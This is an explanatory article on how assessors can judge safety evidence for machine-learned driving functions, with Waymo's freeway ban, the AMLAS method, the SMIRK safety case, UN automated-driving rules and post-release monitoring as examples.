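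California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame and one that tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, so the Burlingame cars are probably among the first eight, not the three of 9 November.

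Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times reports that the company was still working on the remedy at the time.

Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, had criticised this pattern in June in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He counts flooded roads, school buses and construction zones as three problems where Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and then had further incidents. He considers restrictions hard to carry out because the company must know about every hazard in time. The closures of April and May support this view. A list of planned construction sites can keep a car out of those sites, but not out of a lane that a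 crew closed ten minutes ago. Koopman also asks whether a switch to end-to-end learning has made the faults harder to fix, but he offers no evidence that it has.

A restriction needs hold-out tests just as a retrained network does. After the Phoenix incidents, testers could have staged a closure that wasn't in any database and began beyond the last ramp. They could have run two more similar scenarios, one with the cones farther apart and one with a single patrol car instead of cones. They would also have needed a test with a row of cones on the hard shoulder and every lane open, to check for unnecessary braking.

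The DMV says it will keep its ban until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The closures used in that demonstration would be hold-out scenarios if the DMV chose them itself and didn't announce them in advance.

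## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

The DMV will probably have to judge Waymo's corrective action largely from tests it didn't run. An assessor of the emergency brake is in a similar position. The manufacturer hands over a set of passed tests and claims that its development assumptions hold and that training was adequate. To get from the passes to the claim, the assessor has to accept several premises:

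- The record of assumptions leaves out nothing important.
- The test scenarios are independent of the ones the developers worked with.
- The test environment is credible.
- The team did enough runs.
- The car that passed is the same as the one on sale.
- The car passed because the detector worked, not because another component made up for its errors.

If the assessor is 90 per cent sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six are true is 53 per cent. The brake may still be safe if one premise is false, but the tests would no longer show that it is.

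### Assumptions and scenarios

Random driving can show roughly how incomplete a list of assumptions is, although no test can prove that the list is complete. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

Suppose testers log 2,000 random encounters with pedestrians and note every circumstance that isn't on the developers' list. They find 46 kinds, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next encounter shows a new kind is about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 per cent, so a car that passes 200 people a day would meet one about once a day. Most of these will be harmless, such as a man carrying a surfboard, but a developer who calls the list nearly complete would have to explain this rate.

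The record is also evidence. If it lists 60 assumptions and no test refuted any of them, the assumptions were probably worded too vaguely, or someone edited the record afterwards. A record with eight refuted assumptions, each with a date and the change that followed, would be more convincing.

It's harder to show that the scenarios were independent. An access log records who opened the file of hold-out scenarios, but not whether a developer saw a dummy with a walking frame being unloaded in the car park. The assessor can instead compare results. If the detector first marks the dummy at an average of 38 m in scenarios the developers knew but 29 m in the hold-out scenarios, the gap suggests that they tuned the detector to the known scenarios, even if the car stops in both. The hold-out scenarios might also be harder, so the testers should run a version of the detector from before the tuning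 on both sets. If that version does equally well on both, difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

### Environment, runs and version

If the evidence comes from a simulator, the assessor needs a comparison with track measurements of the quantity in question, because a simulator that reproduces stopping distances accurately may still simulate dusk poorly. A test track also only approximates a street, so if the results depend on a dummy, the assessor should ask whether the testers also tried a real person in front of a parked car.

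The number of successful runs can mislead if the team decided when to stop after seeing the results. Completing 59 runs without a failure supports an upper bound of 5 per cent on the failure rate, but only if the team planned 59 runs in advance. If the team instead restarts the count after each failure, on the grounds that it has adjusted something, a car that fails in 5 per cent of runs will still complete 59 in a row after about 390 runs on average. The assessor therefore needs the total number of runs, including those the team declared invalid, and the date on which the team wrote down the plan.

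The released car often differs from the tested one for a good reason, such as a late fix for a fault found in testing. The assessor can find such differences by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anything in the file changes. The test log should contain a fingerprint for each of the network, the planner, the sensor software and the settings, along with the part numbers of the camera and windscreen. For each difference, the manufacturer has to repeat the affected tests or explain why the change can't matter. It can rarely give that explanation for a retrained network. Waymo says its trouble with school buses began with an ordinary software release.

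### When the radar covers for the detector

After the team retrained the emergency braking function, the car still hit dummies behind shopping trolleys and walking frames in 6 of 20 runs. Suppose the team then adds the radar rule for anything moving into the car's path at walking pace, and the car stops in all 40 runs with these dummies. The rule caused this improvement, since the detector is unchanged.

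A similar problem can arise in more complicated cars. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design in which several sensors feed one database of objects. Because the database has limited room, it must merge some objects and discard others. If the log records only that the database contained a pedestrian, nobody can tell whether the camera contributed anything. The log should also record which sensor each object came from.

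The most direct check is to remove one source at a time:

| Setup, 40 runs each | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 |
| Radar rule switched off | 12 |
| Detector's marks withheld from the planner | 2 |

The complete system meets its requirement in these runs, but the detector's training is inadequate for this class. A manufacturer could reasonably reply that redundancy exists to cover such weaknesses. It then has to state in the assurance case that the car depends on the radar to detect people behind trolleys, and a change of radar supplier is a reason to repeat the tests.

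The car's failure rate also depends on whether the detector and the radar rule fail in the same runs. The detector alone fails in 30 per cent of runs and the radar rule in 5 per cent. If these failures are independent, both occur together in 1.5 per cent of runs. If the radar rule fails only when the detector also fails, both occur together in 5 per cent. The 40 stops are too few to distinguish these cases, because a car that fails in 5 per cent of runs still has a 13 per cent chance of completing 40 without a collision.

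The two collisions that occurred with the detector's marks withheld are more informative. If the dummy paused in the middle of the road both times, so that the radar no longer tracked it as moving at walking pace, the testers can stage 20 runs of the complete system with the same kind of pause. These runs would test the detector in a situation where no other component would compensate if it missed the dummy.

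### Are vehicle tests too few to matter?

For rare failures, a few hundred track runs add little to a million simulated ones. If the simulator is accurate, a million simulated runs without a collision show that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, while 300 collision-free track runs can only show that it is below 1 per cent.

But every simulated run shares the simulator's errors. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the real car has a weakness the simulator does not reproduce, and that this weakness would make the car fail in 20 per cent of runs on wet nights. Another million simulated runs would leave that chance at 10 per cent. Twenty successful runs on a wet track at night would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent, because a car with this weakness would have only about a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. If the weakness caused failures in only 1 per cent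 of runs, the same 20 passes would reduce the chance only to about 8 per cent.

A small number of vehicle tests can expose frequent failures that the simulator can't reproduce, so the team should choose tests that target such failures. For example, 167 runs in the IIHS tests were enough to find two cars on the market that never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips. The manufacturers had presumably done far more component tests and simulations, although they may have known about the weakness and accepted it.

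### A method for the whole argument

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, and each ends with an argument of its own. For the emergency brake, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which hazards the detector can contribute to, in which traffic and together with which radar and planner |
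| 2. Requirements | The car stops for pedestrians if the detector marks them within 25 m and never misses anyone five times in a row |
| 3. Data | The images match these requirements, and the team keeps the training, internal test and verification sets apart |
| 4. Learning | The trained network meets the requirements on the internal test set |
| 5. Verification | It also meets them on data that had no influence on training |
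| 6. Deployment | The complete car meets its own safety requirements with the detector installed |

Vehicle integration tests belong to the last stage, but the method lets a team return to earlier stages. A failure with walking frames may therefore lead to a new requirement and then to new data.

A team can still complete all six stages without thinking of children on scooters, unless someone takes the scenarios for stage 6 from another source.

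Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety argument holds only in its stated context. They provide reusable argument patterns with blanks for each project's details, but warn that using such arguments inappropriately can be dangerous. An assessor should be suspicious if the context stated for an emergency brake resembles that of a motorway function. The method is mainly for conventional networks that learn from labelled examples before release, not for generative models. A manufacturer that bases its driving function on a large language model would first have to justify using the method.

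### SMIRK, a published safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built a pedestrian emergency braking system and published both the software and the complete safety case for its learned component. They believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of the AMLAS method by people who didn't develop it. The paper repeatedly cites Gauerhof and colleagues' work on pedestrian crossings for its requirements.

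SMIRK runs in a commercial-grade simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately minimal. The safety argument depends on the car staying within that domain. The system also checks while driving whether an image is unlike the training data. This check partly compensates for an incomplete list of scenarios, but an assessor would still have to ask whether the system brakes when it finds such an image. If it doesn't, it might hit a child in a robot costume, but braking for every unfamiliar image will cause false stops.

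After integrating the network into SMIRK, Borg and colleagues tested it in the closed loop, with the simulated car braking for pedestrians, partly because Ul Haq and colleagues had shown how much tests on separate images can miss. Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's learned component. SMIRK exists only in simulation, so this conclusion applies only to the simulated car. A real version would need new evidence for everything that depends on real light, radar echoes or tyres.

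The safety case became large despite the small domain because AMLAS calls for 34 different pieces of evidence. Producing that evidence for an emergency brake on city streets would take far more data and tests.

The paper also reports three lessons, one of which is that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, meaning those without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects someone put into it, so it may lack the posters, reflections and inflatable Father Christmases found on real streets. The evidence that SMIRK avoids false stops is therefore weaker than the evidence that it detects pedestrians.

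They also found evaluating object detectors so unintuitive that a team needs training in it. For example, a test may count a person as found only if the detector's box overlaps the correct one by at least 60 per cent. A box around the upper half of a child overlaps by 50 per cent, so it counts as a miss, even though the planner could have braked in time.

The formula that ranks candidate networks weighs missed people against false stops. Suppose network A misses 2 people in 100 and causes a false stop once in 1,000 approaches, while network B misses 4 people in 100 and causes a false stop once in 10,000. The weights in the formula determine which network goes into the car. Borg and colleagues say that the whole team has to agree on this trade-off. An assessor should find out who chose the weights, since it may have been an engineer who thought of them as a technical setting.

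### What the standard and the UN rules require

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should verify and validate the AI system, argue for its safety and monitor it in operation, but each project sets its own pass criteria. The specification is voluntary and has no date of application. Manufacturers follow it because a customer asks for it or because their own assurance case refers to it.

The rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 come in two versions, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global template for others. China has also published its own standard:

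| Document | Who has to follow it | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturers seeking approval in the EU, Japan, South Korea and other countries that apply it | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Nobody until a country, such as the US or Canada, writes it into its own law | None |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Manufacturers of cars, buses and lorries with automated driving of Level 3 or 4 | 1 July 2027 for new types, 1 July 2028 for all types |

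(At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. At Level 4, the system can manage without the driver in its operational design domain.)

On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the regulation in the first row. It takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after its publication in July. The Chinese dates come from GlobalAutoRegs.

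Neither UN document covers the emergency brake, though both would cover a driverless taxi with the same detector. They apply to systems at Level 3 and above, which perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington.

The manufacturer of such a taxi has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The lawyers expect validation to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and they expect regulators to check that the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report significant safety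 events.

The rules contain few fixed tests. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This suits learned functions, because developers could train a network to pass any fixed test, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on how critically the assessor reads the safety case.

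Guidance to accompany the rules was still in draft in the summer, and it creates no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs summarises several proposals for it from April and May 2026:

- Assessors may run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. They may choose them by looking at the safety claims in the manufacturer's case.
- Manufacturers may measure coverage by environment, driving skill, type of scenario or traffic rule, but none of these is enough alone.
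- If the system helps cause a collision during the manufacturer's tests, the manufacturer has to show before approval that the final version addresses the cause.

The last proposal would make it harder to discard a failed run as invalid. The advice on confirmatory tests has a weakness, however, because an assessor who chooses scenarios only from the manufacturer's claims will miss whatever the manufacturer forgot. At least some scenarios should come from accident records or another manufacturer's recalls, such as Waymo's recall involving a crookedly towed vehicle.

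The American position is less definite. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought public comment on the draft template, but as of May the US still had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Covington. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Monitoring assumptions after release

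Once the emergency brake is on sale, 10,000 cars driven for an hour a day produce more evidence in a week than the test team did in a year. To make use of it, the manufacturer has to decide before release what to measure, which result counts as a warning and who has to act on it:

| Assumption | Quantity | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector marks pedestrians by 25 m at night | Late first marks | 20 in a week | Review the images within a day, then repeat the situation on the track |
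| The car can brake at 6 m/s² on every road in the operational design domain | Average deceleration in full stops from about 50 km/h | Any stop below 6 m/s² | Check the tyres and road, then recalculate the detection distance |
| A child runs out once in 10,000 hours | Such events in recorded driving | 45 in 30 days, where 30 would be normal | Recalculate the expected number of collisions |

The first icy morning will probably trigger the warning about braking. That would be useful because it would show that nobody had excluded ice from the operational design domain. No staged test could settle the third assumption.

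In the first row, a mark is late if the detector first marks a person less than 25 m away even though the radar was already tracking that person farther away. Someone who steps out from behind a van at 15 m doesn't count. If the release tests suggest one late mark per 1,000 night-time encounters, and the cars have 10,000 such encounters a week, the manufacturer should expect about ten late marks a week.

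The weekly count will vary by chance. If the true average is ten, the count will reach the threshold of 20 and cause a false warning about once in 290 weeks, or roughly every five and a half years. If the rate doubles, perhaps because long dark coats have become fashionable that winter, the chance of a warning is 53 per cent in the first week and 90 per cent within three weeks. A lower threshold would react sooner, but people stop taking warnings seriously if most of them are false.

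A local problem can still go unnoticed in the total. Suppose one city accounts for 500 of the weekly encounters, and late marks there become ten times as common because of new street lighting. The average for all cars rises from 10 to 14.5 late marks a week, which triggers a warning in only about one week in ten. With a separate threshold of four late marks for that city, the chance of a warning is 73 per cent each week. But if the manufacturer divides all its encounters among 20 cities of this size and applies the same threshold to each, it will get a false warning about every 29 weeks.

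A check for late marks also misses any person whom the detector never marks. The cars should therefore also save the images whenever the driver brakes hard for something that the radar tracks but the detector doesn't mark. Someone then has to look at these images, and most will show other cars or an empty road.

Suppose the review confirms that the detector marks people late under the new lighting. The manufacturer shouldn't simply switch off automatic braking in that city, because the system would then not brake for people at all. It can leave the braking on, tell owners about the limitation, record the refuted assumption and start the repair with images from those streets. The operator of a driverless taxi can also keep it off those streets until the repair has passed its own tests.

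The UN rules will require this general kind of monitoring for the systems they cover, but a proposed passage in the guidance says that analysing an event doesn't have to lead to corrective action (GlobalAutoRegs). That is sensible for a single late mark, but the threshold needs a date and someone responsible for it, or the manufacturer could analyse every event and never act. On 2 October, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs).

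Better records will help investigators find the cause. Amendments from June require automated vehicles to save images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). At 50 km/h, the images from before the event cover the last 97 m of the approach. If they come from the camera that the detector uses, investigators could replay them through the network, as the testers did with the bicycle.

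### An assessor's questions

| Question | Sufficient answer | Insufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| What might the list of assumptions leave out? | "In 2,000 random encounters, we found 46 unlisted circumstances, 12 of them only once. Here is what we did about each." | "Our experts reviewed the list." |
| Could the developers have prepared for these scenarios? | "Another team wrote them, and the detector does as well on them as on the ones we knew." | "We protected the files with a password." |
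| Why should I trust the simulator at dusk? | "Here are the detection distances at dusk from the simulator and the track." | "The whole industry uses it." |
| How many runs did you do? | "We planned 299 and did 304. Here are the recordings of the five we discarded." | "The last 59 were all successful." |
| Is this the car on sale? | "The fingerprints match except for one file, and we repeated the tests that it affects." | "We've made only minor changes since." |
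| Would it have stopped without the radar rule? | "Not always. Here are the runs with the rule switched off, and the case says that we depend on it." | "It stopped every time." |
| What happens if an assumption fails next year? | "At 20 late marks in a week, this person has to start a review within a day." | "We monitor all our cars continuously." |
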